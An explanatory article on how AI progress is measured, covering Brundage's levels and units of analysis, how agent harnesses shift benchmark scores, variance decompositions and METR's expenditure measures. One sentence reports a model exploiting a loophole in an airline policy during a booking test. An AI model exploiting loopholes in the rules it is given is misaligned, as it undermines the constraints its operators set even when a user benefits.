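# Units and Levels of Analysis for Measuring AI Progress

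## The four levels at which AI progress can be measured

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) can be measured by tracking changes over time at four levels of analysis: a single system on many tasks, the best specialised system for each task, people who work with AI systems, and the ideas in the research literature. Each level also requires choosing a unit of analysis, which is the exact configuration under test, such as one model with stated software, hardware and budget. Two people who choose different levels or units can disagree about the pace of AI progress without either being wrong.

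*How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues, 2025) tested how good general-purpose models are at machine vision, the branch of AI that deals with images, by giving them the field's standard tasks. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, named the right category for 77.2% of the photographs in ImageNet, a long-established image collection, compared with 90.9% for a specialised classifier. In object detection, where a system must draw a box around each object, GPT-4o scored 60.6 out of 100 and the specialist model Co-DETR scored 91.3. The scoring rule accepted any box that overlapped the true one by at least half.

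Some of that gap came from the test method. GPT-4o answered in text and was poor at giving coordinates, so the researchers had it find each object by zooming into the cells of a grid. When they put the specialist's boxes through the same grid, its score hardly changed under the lenient rule. Under a stricter rule, which requires an overlap of three quarters, its score fell from 86.2 to 52.8. GPT-4o scored 32.0 under the stricter rule, so the specialist's lead shrank from 54 points to 21.

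The results are different for a newer general system. *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (Gabeur, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes Vision Banana, a version of Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro given a little extra training so that it answers questions about a picture by painting another picture. Told to mark a skateboard in yellow, it colours the skateboard's pixels, and a program reads off the region. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes in which every pixel belongs to a class such as road or person, Vision Banana scored 69.9 and SAM 3, a leading specialist model for this kind of work, scored 65.2. Neither had trained on Cityscapes. SegMan-L, a specialist that had, scored 84.2. In the same month, then, the generalist was ahead of one specialist and far behind another on the same benchmark. Training on a benchmark does not always produce the higher score, however.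 On ReasonSeg, where the system must work out which object an indirect description refers to, Vision Banana with help from a language model scored 79.3, while a specialist trained on that benchmark scored 65.0.

A hospital manager would instead want to know how well radiologists and AI software detect cancer together. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In one group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, AI software determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan and helped them spot suspicious findings. Radiologists and software together caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% in the group screened without AI. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of women without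 cancer in both groups.

In another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist with AI detected 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and AI alone detected 0.98 times as many, according to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. Both margins of error reach or cross 1.00, so the trial supports the claim that neither arrangement did materially worse than two radiologists, but it does not establish that either did better.

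Progress can also take the form of a new method, which no score measures directly. Gabeur and colleagues argue that training a network to produce images teaches it to understand them, much as training on text prepares language models for many language tasks. If they are right, the field has gained such a method, regardless of what happens to the record on Cityscapes.

### Benchmark, model, harness and agent

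A benchmark, such as Cityscapes, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The rule can matter as much as the tasks. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a system that succeeds on 75% of its attempts. It will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time, but at least once in three attempts about 98% of the time. Which of the three numbers to use depends on whether the user needs one good answer or a dependable service. A rule can also be wrong. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed under the rule as written, even though it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result.

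A model is the trained network alone. It takes in text or images and produces an output, but it cannot open a file or run a program by itself. To do that, it needs a harness, the software that supplies context, memory and tools, carries out the model's actions and determines when to stop. A model and a harness together form an agent, which can act over many steps. Anthropic points out that testing an agent therefore tests both the model and the harness. Changes to the surrounding procedure can change a score substantially (GPT-4o's detection score was 17.7 when Ramachandran and colleagues simply asked it for coordinates).

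The terms "harness" and "scaffold" do not have settled meanings. Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) opens with a question that one of its authors had posted after a research conference, asking what people mean by the two words. Anthropic treats them as synonyms, but it also uses "evaluation harness" for the infrastructure that hands out tasks, records the attempts and grades them. A reader who sees "harness" in a results table should check whether it refers to the scaffold or to the evaluation infrastructure.

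### Brundage's levels and units

In December 2015, Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, described four levels at which one could model AI progress: how well one exemplar agent does on a wide range of tasks, how far the ideas in the research literature have advanced, how well people and machines perform together, and how well various specialised agents do, each on its own task. His paper, *Modeling Progress in AI* (Brundage, 2015), addressed a debate in which people made confident claims about mass unemployment or runaway machine intelligence without saying what they thought AI progress consisted of.

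He offered these as examples, in a single sentence, and did not claim that the list was complete or that its items never overlap. They do overlap, since the software in the Swedish trial is a specialised system that a person could also test alone, and Vision Banana needed a second model for some of its results. The list is most useful as a set of questions to ask about any claim of progress.

| Level | Question it answers | A present-day measure |
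|---|---|---|
| One agent on many tasks | How much can a single system do? | Epoch Capabilities Index |
| Specialised systems, each on its own task | What is the best that any system achieves on each task? | Best score on Cityscapes |
| Human-machine systems | How well do people do the job with AI? | Share of cancers caught in the MASAI trial |
| Ideas in the research literature | How far have the methods themselves improved? | Training compute needed to reach a fixed capability |

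The first and last measures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI trends. Its index combines results from many benchmarks into one capability score for each model. The last measure is indirect, since it treats needing less compute (the amount of calculation used in training) as a sign of better methods. An important idea may take years to reduce the compute needed.

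Brundage's main claim about the levels is that the choice among them should depend on the purpose of the measurement. Someone who wants to know whether software could take over a customer service job learns little from seeing one system handle language well and another handle images well, because the job needs both abilities in one agent. A radiology department that intends to keep its radiologists needs to know what they achieve with the software, which does not have to combine every ability the job requires. Brundage therefore expected research on technological unemployment to need different models of progress from research on an intelligence explosion, a hypothetical process in which AI systems rapidly improve their own abilities.

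After choosing a level, one must still choose a unit. Brundage again uses machine vision as an example. One could measure how well an algorithm performs on an average consumer's computer or on the largest computer cluster in the world. Performance may well be higher on the cluster, but performance on the consumer's computer may be more relevant, for instance to someone asking what ordinary buyers can run at home.

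Hardware belongs in the description of the unit because it affects results in more than one way. Faster chips let researchers train larger networks on more data in a reasonable time, which raises performance, and they let a finished system do the same task sooner. Better software has both effects too, and some software is designed to spread the work over more machines. A score alone doesn't show these effects. Brundage added that the availability of training data and the amount of human tuning behind a result can also change how impressive it is. He concluded that it may be more useful to speak of "states of the art" than of one state of the art, and he asked researchers to state the variables behind a result and quantify them where they can. Such a claim would give the score along with the hardware, the amount of training data and the amount of expert help used to achieve it.

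Epoch AI has made similar comparisons, but between different models, whereas Brundage held the algorithm fixed and varied the machine. In August 2025 it estimated that a single top gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, could run models that matched the best language models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the true lag may be somewhat longer, since the makers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks. The gap is shorter when models are not limited to one card. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson, in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, put the lag of the most capable freely downloadable models behind the best closed ones at four months on average since January 2026. These comparisons show that the state of the art in home computing can be most of a year behind that in data centres.

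### Why benchmark scores were not enough

AI researchers had many tests in 2015. Brundage drew on a survey of them by José Hernández-Orallo, who distinguished evaluations of a specific task, such as one vision benchmark, from evaluations of a general ability, such as perception. Brundage had two criticisms of this literature.

A benchmark result is static because it records only where one agent or one capability stands. To measure how fast the field is moving and project its progress in a principled way, a researcher needs a series of results set against time or a measure of effort, such as research funding. Forecasters in other technologies have already worked this way, and have often found that a simple exponential curve described past improvement surprisingly well. Vision Banana's score of 69.9 on Cityscapes, on its own, doesn't show the rate of improvement or how much of the improvement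 came from bigger computers.

Brundage's second complaint was that researchers designed benchmarks to spur work on a particular problem and seldom asked how one benchmark relates to another. The scores alone do not show whether a five-point gain on Cityscapes is a larger advance than a five-point gain on ImageNet, or whether either makes a general assistant more capable. Most forecasters did not address this problem. They asked when "human-level AI" would arrive, although AI already far exceeded people at some tasks while lagging at others. Brundage proposed a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top, abilities such as language and vision in the middle, and single tasks at the bottom. A theory of progress would then explain how progress at one layer relates to progress at the next.

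Epoch AI's work with the Epoch Capabilities Index now comes close to the dynamic model Brundage wanted, at the level of individual models. The index puts many benchmarks on one scale, so it can be used to measure the rate of progress. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer), while models without this training have gained 6 points a year. Epoch AI has also used the index to separate the effects of more training compute and better software, and estimates that the training compute needed to reach the same capability falls about sixfold each year. The index still doesn't link progress in individual models to progress at the other levels. For example, a 14-point rise can't be converted into the number of extra cancers a radiologist would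 find with the help of software.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020), a research agenda published five years after Brundage's paper, returned to the question of overall progress. It used the Delphi technique, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see a summary of everyone's answers and then give ratings. Of the 32 experts invited, fifteen answered, and twelve went on to rate the resulting questions from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility. "How do we best evaluate overall AI progress?" scored 3.93 for importance and 3.0 for feasibility, against averages of 3.83 and 3.35 across all questions. Only eleven people rated it, and they disagreed a good deal, so these differences from the average are weak evidence. The researchers went further than their panel and called it perhaps the most important and most challenging question in the subject.

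They addressed Brundage directly under a separate heading on how to model AI progress. They wrote that few people had tried to model it, and they wanted to see models with several inputs of the kind he had proposed. For measuring overall progress, they suggested a new discipline comparable to psychometrics (the science of testing human mental abilities) but not tied to humans. The panel rated that idea 3.0 for importance, among the lowest ratings in the exercise. It rated narrower questions higher, giving 4.26 to the question of which performance metrics are relevant and effective, and 4.2 to how to judge the quality of a benchmark's signal.

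## The model and the software around it

Brundage asked researchers to report the hardware, data and expert help behind a result. For an agent, researchers must also report the harness, the software around the model, because it affects every step of a task. When researchers ran the same model in different harnesses in 2026, its score changed by more than 70 points on one benchmark and by less than one point on another.

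### How a harness enters a score

*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's run as a loop in which the model only proposes actions and the harness handles everything else. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran five models on computer tasks in four harnesses that do this work differently. The harnesses, OpenHands, PI, openJiuwen and DeepSeek Harness, all accept models from any company.

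The loop starts with observation, in which the harness turns the computer's output, such as an error message or the contents of a file, into text the model can read. In one task, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had to move some text to the left side of an image. In both the PI and openJiuwen harnesses, it wrote a command that left an image editor waiting for input indefinitely. PI sets no time limit on commands, so the model received nothing more and the run ended at the 40-minute deadline without an output file. openJiuwen stopped the command after 300 seconds and returned a timeout message. The model then identified the mistake in its script, found that the hung command had already written the image, checked the image and passed the task in 11 minutes.

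The harness assembles the context, the text the model receives before each step. The context contains the instructions, descriptions of the available tools and some of the run's history. The model has no other access to what has happened in the run. Memory is material, such as notes or summaries, that the harness saves between steps and can put back into the context later.

Control covers retries and unfinished steps. If a reply reaches the length limit, PI ends the run, whereas openJiuwen keeps the partial reasoning and prompts the model to continue. openJiuwen resumed 100 runs this way, and 48 of them went on to earn some credit.

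A harness's action format and its stopping rule can together affect a score. The harness can turn a model's proposal into an operation on the computer only if the proposal is in a particular format. In OpenHands, Kimi K3 often left out a required part of the command for editing a file. OpenHands stops a run after the same action fails several times. It stopped 55 runs for this reason, 48 of them because of Kimi K3's faulty edit command, and only one of those runs scored above zero. Kimi K3 did not make this error in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files.

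The harnesses seldom repaired anything themselves. In ten pairs of runs that Li, Zhou and colleagues examined closely, the models started 180 of the 192 responses to a failure. The outcome often depended on whether the harness had given the model a usable error message.

### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

Context and memory matter a great deal on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small, unfamiliar games without instructions, where the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested about 500 members of the public. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished it. An agent's score depends on how much it completes and how few actions it needs compared with that baseline.

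ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for OpenAI's September 2026 model in two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface and lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses features the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize tested Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers.

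| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (nearest $100) | Cost, Provider Adapter (nearest $100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

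The two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. The Provider Adapter added 36 points at maximum effort in both harnesses and about 80 points at low effort.

This pattern is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Changing the effort moved Astra's score by 45 points in the Standard harness but by only 3 in the Provider Adapter. A researcher who tested only one harness could therefore conclude that effort matters enormously or hardly at all, depending on the harness.

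A likely reason is that a model without its earlier reasoning has to do extra work to reconstruct the state of the game before each move. But the Provider Adapter scores are also so close to 100% that effort had little room to raise them, so effort might matter in that harness too on harder games. The loss of earlier reasoning also doesn't explain why Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low effort in the Standard harness.

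On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses at the same effort setting, it also used 49% fewer tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) with the Provider Adapter. Maximum effort cost the least in both harnesses, even though the model reasons more per step at that setting.

ARC Prize also tried Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let the model write and run programs in a protected environment. Astra wrote a set of tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a route-finding program, then added programs for combat and moving patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the people who set the human baseline could not run code.

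### A shared interface or the settings used in deployment

OpenAI had challenged the official test in July 2026 with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had an official score of 7.8%. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but had to work out the game again at each step. The harness also dropped the oldest messages when the history grew beyond 175,000 characters.

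OpenAI replaced both features. With retained reasoning, the model's earlier thinking stays in the conversation, so a plan formed on one move is available on the next. With compaction, a summary replaces older material when the conversation gets too long, so the model keeps the main points of what it learned early in the game. With both settings, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as much output. Because the two settings were changed together, the result does not show how much each contributed. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

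The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with the record at the time, held by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists at 30.16%. The two scores come from different sets of games as well as different harnesses. The public games were easier for Sol even in the official harness, where it scored 13.3% on them, compared with its official score of 7.8%.

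ARC Prize argues that a shared minimal interface allows a consistent comparison across companies. The Standard harness provides all the information needed to solve each game and leaves the choice of what to write down to the model. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and believes that a system with this ability should be able to solve the games under these conditions. Written notes also let researchers follow part of what the model is doing. ARC Prize found a compact shorthand for objects, rules and plans in Astra's notes, but it cannot read the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves.

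OpenAI argues that the settings are part of the system it builds. It trains its models with their reasoning kept in the conversation, and it runs them that way in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. A test that removes the reasoning therefore measures the model under conditions that users of those products do not encounter. OpenAI recommends its own settings for comparing models, and it has an interest in settings that raise its models' scores.

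Part of the disagreement is about whether it is fair to test every model through the same interface, since that interface may lack a feature that one model relies on and another does not. According to The Decoder, the dispute centered on whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI-style interface without features that Anthropic's interface already offered. If so, some of the gap between Sol and Claude came from the interface. Using different settings for each company also has a weakness, because the scores then compare the companies' memory software as well as their models.

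In reply, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, ruled out harnesses that are built to solve the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that are available to every customer. He granted that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but found this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

An experiment in *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) supports his caution about custom-made harnesses. The researchers had one model study how another behaved on three programming tasks and then improve that second model's harness. The new harness raised the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.12 on those tasks and by 0.06 on other tasks of the same type. It had no clear benefit on unrelated tasks. Tuning a harness to a few tasks can therefore raise scores on them by more than it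 improves the agent elsewhere.

ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains the two labels. Its *Results* table, which runs to 20 November 2026, lists ARC-AGI-3 scores of 100.00% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The table gives only one ARC-AGI-3 score per model and doesn't name the harness. These three scores are close to Astra's with the Provider Adapter, but the table doesn't show whether the models used it. Other recent models remain near the bottom. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, compared with 81.7% on the preceding benchmark, ARC-AGI-2.

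### Splitting a score into model, harness and interaction

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, propose a way to measure how much of the difference between scores comes from the models and how much from the harnesses. It uses variance, the average squared distance of a set of scores from their mean. For a grid in which every model runs in every harness, the variance splits exactly into three parts:

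Var(B) = Var_M(E_H[B]) + Var_H(E_M[B]) + Var(interaction)

B is the benchmark score. E_H[B] is one model's average score over all harnesses, and Var_M(E_H[B]) measures how much these averages differ between models. Similarly, E_M[B] is one harness's average score over all models, and Var_H(E_M[B]) measures how much these averages differ between harnesses. The interaction is the remaining variance, which is large when particular pairings of model and harness score much higher or lower than expected from those averages.

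As a small example, Li, Zhou and colleagues tested pairings of model and software on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark of hard command-line jobs. The table shows how many tasks each pairing solved.

| | OpenHands | PI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 | 19 | 27.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 38 | 34.5 |
| Average | 33.5 | 28.5 | 31 |

The models' averages are each 3.5 tasks from the overall average of 31, so the model variance is 3.5² = 12.25. The harnesses' averages are each 2.5 tasks from it, so the harness variance is 2.5² = 6.25. If the two effects simply added up, Claude in OpenHands would have solved 31 − 3.5 + 2.5 = 30 tasks, but it solved 36. The other three combinations also differ from their predicted values by six tasks, so the interaction variance is 6² = 36. The three variances total 54.5, and the interaction accounts for about two thirds of that.

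These four cells show the study's largest reversal between the two models, so they are not typical. Claude led by 8 percentage points in OpenHands and trailed by 30 in PI. Chance is unlikely to explain all of this 38-point change, which is about three times its standard error (the usual size of a chance fluctuation) on a rough calculation that treats every result as independent. However, the researchers counted only one run per task and did not measure how much scores vary when the same pairing repeats a task.

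Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept two designs for comparing models. One, the locked-harness design, runs every model in the same specified harness. It costs little to run and gives a clear ranking, but the ranking holds only for that harness. In the example, Claude leads by five tasks if the locked harness is OpenHands, and GPT-6 Astra leads by 19 if it is PI.

A factorial design runs every model in every harness. The smallest version tests two models in two harnesses and keeps the task order, computing environment, grading script, model settings and stopping rules the same. This design can show whether the models' ranking changes with the harness, but it requires more runs. Testing five models in four harnesses takes twenty passes through the benchmark, compared with five passes in one locked harness.

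For factorial tests, Zhang, Xu and colleagues recommend reporting how often two models swap ranks, along with partial eta-squared, a measure of interaction equal to SS_interaction / (SS_interaction + SS_error). SS is a sum of squared deviations, and the error is the variation that the model, the harness and their pairing do not explain. Partial eta-squared tends to be too high in small grids, and a large value does not prove that any ranking changed. With either design, they want testers to publish a "harness card" that lists details such as the tools, context handling, retry rules and the points at which a person must approve an action.

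### Whether the harness matters more than the model

Zhang, Xu and colleagues go further and claim that, on long tasks and among comparable leading models, the harness often affects the score more than the model does. They tested three models on 100 programming tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, with two runs in each of three harnesses. The most basic harness had no context compression, retries or checks. The middle one compressed the context and retried failed tool calls. The fullest also checked the agent's work, detected loops and could return to an earlier state.

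Moving from the barest harness to the fullest raised the score of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 by 13 points and the scores of GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 by 8.5 points each. Within any one harness, the models' scores differed by at most 5 points. The variance between harnesses, averaged over the models, was 18.48, which is 7.8 times the variance between models, averaged over the harnesses (2.37).

Both averages include the interaction. The formula, applied to the published scores, gives 0.56 for the models, 16.67 for the harnesses and 1.81 for the interaction, so most of the apparent variance between models in this grid depends on which model is paired with which harness. The researchers also count six changes in model order among nine possible comparisons. Two of the six depend on Kimi K2.6's half-point lead over GPT-5.4 in the middle harness, or one extra success in 200 attempts.

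The choice of models affects the result more. The researchers picked these three because their scores on a coding leaderboard were close, and they built the harnesses to differ. Low model variance and high harness variance were therefore likely before the experiment began. The researchers limit their claim to comparable models and say that the ratio is not universal. They also acknowledge that they have no independent test of which models are comparable, since the leaderboard scores they used depend on harnesses too.

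Two studies from October 2026 did not select their models for similar scores. Li, Zhou and colleagues tested five models in four harnesses on three benchmarks, plus GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 in their makers' own harnesses, for a total of 66 configurations. *When Agents Fail* covers 52,168 runs, mostly from four models in four harnesses, with each task repeated four times. The table shows the variance formula applied to published average scores from these two studies and from Zhang, Xu and colleagues. The interaction column also includes some chance variation.

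| Benchmark | Grid | Models | Harnesses | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 100 tasks | 3 similar models, 3 harnesses | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| LOCA-Bench | 4 models, 4 harnesses | 9% | 67% | 23% |
| TUA-Bench | 5 models, 4 harnesses | 33% | 30% | 37% |
| VitaBench | 4 models, 4 harnesses | 86% | 3% | 11% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 5 models, 4 harnesses | 88% | 2% | 10% |

On Terminal-Bench 4, the five models' average scores ranged from about 7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 54% for GPT-6 Astra. Because this range is so wide, differences between the models account for 88% of the variance. If only Claude and GPT are compared, the models' share falls to 42% and the share due to the interaction between model and software rises to 46%. Whether the model or the software matters more therefore depends partly on which models are compared.

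How much the harness matters also depends on the tasks. *When Agents Fail* tested the same four models in the same four harnesses on LOCA-Bench, which requires planning over a very long context, and VitaBench, which consists of multi-turn service tasks. The harnesses account for 67% of the variance on LOCA-Bench and 3% on VitaBench. On LOCA-Bench, every model did best in OpenAI's Codex harness. MiniMax M3 scored 12.7% in PI and 87.0% in Codex, where OpenAI's own GPT-5.5 scored 76.0%.

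How the harness handles long histories is a plausible cause. It would fit the ARC-AGI-3 results, where the model depends on what it can recall from earlier moves. Terminal-Bench 4 seems to require less handling of long histories. When Li, Zhou and colleagues ran Kimi K3 in openJiuwen, the harness had to compress its context in only 1 of the 63 tasks. This explanation remains a hypothesis because neither study isolated context handling from the other differences between harnesses.

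### Measuring how well a model and harness fit

A harness can produce a good average score across models and still work badly with some of them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues measure this with Model-Harness Fit. They first calculate the Valid Completion Rate, the share of runs that end normally and leave something the grader can score, whether or not it is correct. When they calculate Fit, each valid run earns its task score, from 0 to 1, and every other run earns 0.

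The next step is to average these results for each benchmark and divide by the best average that any tested harness achieved with the same model. Fit is the mean of those ratios over the benchmarks, multiplied by 100. A Fit of 80 means a harness achieves, on average, 80% of the best result seen for that model. Cross-Model Fit is the geometric mean of a harness's Fit scores for several models, which lowers the result for a harness that works poorly with one of them.

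OpenCode, an open-source harness, had the highest Cross-Model Fit, at 87.5, and stayed first when the researchers left out any one model or benchmark. Codex scored 73.6 overall. It had the highest Fit of any harness for the model Qwen3.6, at 91.2, but only 60.5 for Kimi K2.7. PI's overall lead of 3.5 points over Codex is within the margin of error.

Fit does not measure how capable a model is. In OpenCode, Qwen3.6 had a slightly higher Fit than MiniMax M3, even though it solved 22% of one set of programming tasks and MiniMax solved 63%. A model can also complete more runs but do the work less well. On a benchmark of office work spread over several days, Kimi K2.7 completed every run validly in Codex but scored 12.0 out of 100, while in OpenCode it completed 88% of runs and scored 70.4.

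The study also calculates an interaction for each pairing, using valid completion rather than task scores. Kimi K2.7's valid completion rate in Codex was 17.6 percentage points lower than the averages would predict on the programming tasks and 14.4 points higher on LOCA-Bench. Across all six benchmarks, the gains and losses almost cancelled out.

Li, Zhou and colleagues found that a company's own harness is not always the best one for its model. Claude Code was the best harness for Claude Opus 5 on two benchmarks, but OpenHands beat it by 8 points on Terminal-Bench 4. Codex was never the best for GPT-6 Astra. Kimi K3 with openJiuwen was the most consistent pairing, leading on all three benchmarks. The researchers had built the openJiuwen agent from a software framework, and on two of the benchmarks they added a notice of the time remaining. The pairing also led on the third benchmark without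 the notice, so the notice cannot explain the whole result.

### Crossed tests that found small effects

Other experiments from 2026 varied both models and harnesses and found that the harness made little difference. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues gave three models 36 long research tasks, with time limits of 2 to 12 hours, and compared Claude Code, each model's own harness and OpenCode. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7-Code ranked in the same order in every harness. On a scale from 0 to 1, each model's best score from three attempts differed by at most 0.035 between harnesses. Average scores varied more, with Kimi's 0.055 higher in its own harness than in Claude Code. This suggests that the harness mainly affected how consistently the model worked.

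*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on 100 investment banking tasks in three harnesses. GPT-5.2 scored higher in all three, with 54.5 to 56.7 against Claude's 52.9 to 53.2. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Changing the harness altered a model's success rate by 0 to 8 points. With so few tasks, chance could account for most of these differences, and the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. For four of the six combinations of model and harness, the paper's failure analysis also counts one or two fewer solved tasks than the reported success rate implies.

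The design of the tasks may explain much of the contrast with the October studies. In the research tasks, agents received a score at each checkpoint and could adjust their approach. The researchers also told every agent to save its work after each iteration and keep a journal, which gave it a form of memory in any harness. Terminal-Bench 4 gives credit only for a fully correct result, and its agents had to devise their own checks, so a lost message or an early stop can reduce the score for a nearly finished task to zero. The banking benchmark typically grades more than 100 criteria per task, so a single mistake usually lowers the score less.

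The harnesses and models in these tests also differed less, or differed in ways that did not change the ranking. Vats and Golev gave all three harnesses largely the same instructions and the same problem-solving guide, which removed some potential differences between them. On the research tasks, Claude averaged 0.739 in the shared harness and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.663, a gap four times as large as GPT-5.5's gain from switching to its own harness. None of these studies changed one feature of the tasks at a time, so the explanations are still conjecture.

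Harnesses with similar scores used different amounts of time and tokens. GPT-5.2 took an average of 977 seconds per banking task in OpenCode and 1,771 seconds in OpenHands. In Vats and Golev's test, Qwen 3.6 Plus used about 28,000 tokens per solved task in Goose, another open-source harness, and about 1.15 million in OpenCode. Its success rates were 48% in Goose and 50% in OpenCode. The harnesses count tokens differently, which may account for part of the fortyfold gap.

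## How much the system may spend

Harnesses that reach similar scores can use very different numbers of tokens, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing how much the agent could spend. With more money, tokens or time to spend, an agent can reason for longer, check its work or try again, and its score often rises. A curve s(x), which gives the score s at each expenditure x, therefore describes an agent better than a single score does.

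### Four ways to summarise a curve

People who compare agents still want single numbers, and a note by METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, sets out several ways to get one from a curve. An invented example shows how far they can disagree. Agent A scores 50% on a benchmark with a budget of $1 per task and 55% with $100. Agent B scores 30% with $1 and 80% with $100. Suppose that each score rises by a constant amount whenever the budget grows tenfold:

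s_A(x) = 50 + 2.5 log₁₀ x

s_B(x) = 30 + 25 log₁₀ x

The two curves cross at about $7.70, where both agents score 52%. A scores higher below that budget, and B scores higher above it.

Most benchmarks report scores at a fixed budget. In the example, A leads by 20 points at $1 and B leads by 25 points at $100. This measure works well if scores level off at a low budget, because any reasonable budget then gives nearly the same result. It is misleading when scores are still rising at the chosen budget.

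Testers can instead raise the budget until more spending adds little, and report the score at that plateau. They then have to decide how small a gain counts as little. If it is less than 5 points for a tenfold increase in spending, A has already reached its plateau at $1 and B has not reached one at $100. If it is less than 1 point, neither agent has a plateau, so testers have no score to report.

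Expenditure at a fixed score is the smallest budget an agent needs to reach a target score. A needs $1 to score 50%, and B needs about $6.30. To score 80%, B needs $100, while A would need a trillion dollars per task even if its line continued that far. The measure is useful for tracking falling costs, but it has no finite value for an agent that can't reach the target. It would capture all progress only if new models just did the same work as old ones for less money. METR thinks there is some reason to believe that new models also reach scores that earlier ones could hardly have reached at any price.

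The expenditure horizon brings in a human with the same budget. It is the largest budget at which the agent still matches or beats the human:

expenditure horizon = sup{x ≥ 0 : s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)}

Here s_H is the human's curve and "sup" means the upper limit of the set. The measure suits tasks on which agents outperform people on small budgets and people outperform agents on large ones. METR believes this is true of most tasks today. Suppose that people score 10% for $1 of work and 90% for $100, again with a constant gain per tenfold increase in spending. A's horizon is then $12 and B's is $22.

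If people scored 85% at $100 instead, A's horizon would rise only to $14, but B's would rise to $40. B's horizon is less stable because B's curve climbs at a rate closer to that of the human curve, so a small error in either curve moves the crossing point a long way. An agent that beats people at every budget has no finite horizon. For such agents, METR suggests dividing the human's cost of reaching a score by the agent's cost.

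### The expenditure horizon in practice

METR (2026) estimated expenditure horizons on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. Contributors have cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes.

For the human curve, METR interviewed two prolific contributors and had a language model estimate the hours behind each record. METR settled on about 16 hours of work for each 1% of extra speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It scaled up the language model's estimates to match what the contributors remembered, so the two sources are not independent.

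METR then gave six models up to $10,000 and five days each to improve a record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR timed the results again, so their horizons were $0. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did best, with speedups of about 1.5% and 1%. METR estimates all the human work on the contest at around $250,000, so these contributions are small by comparison.

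The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon, Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

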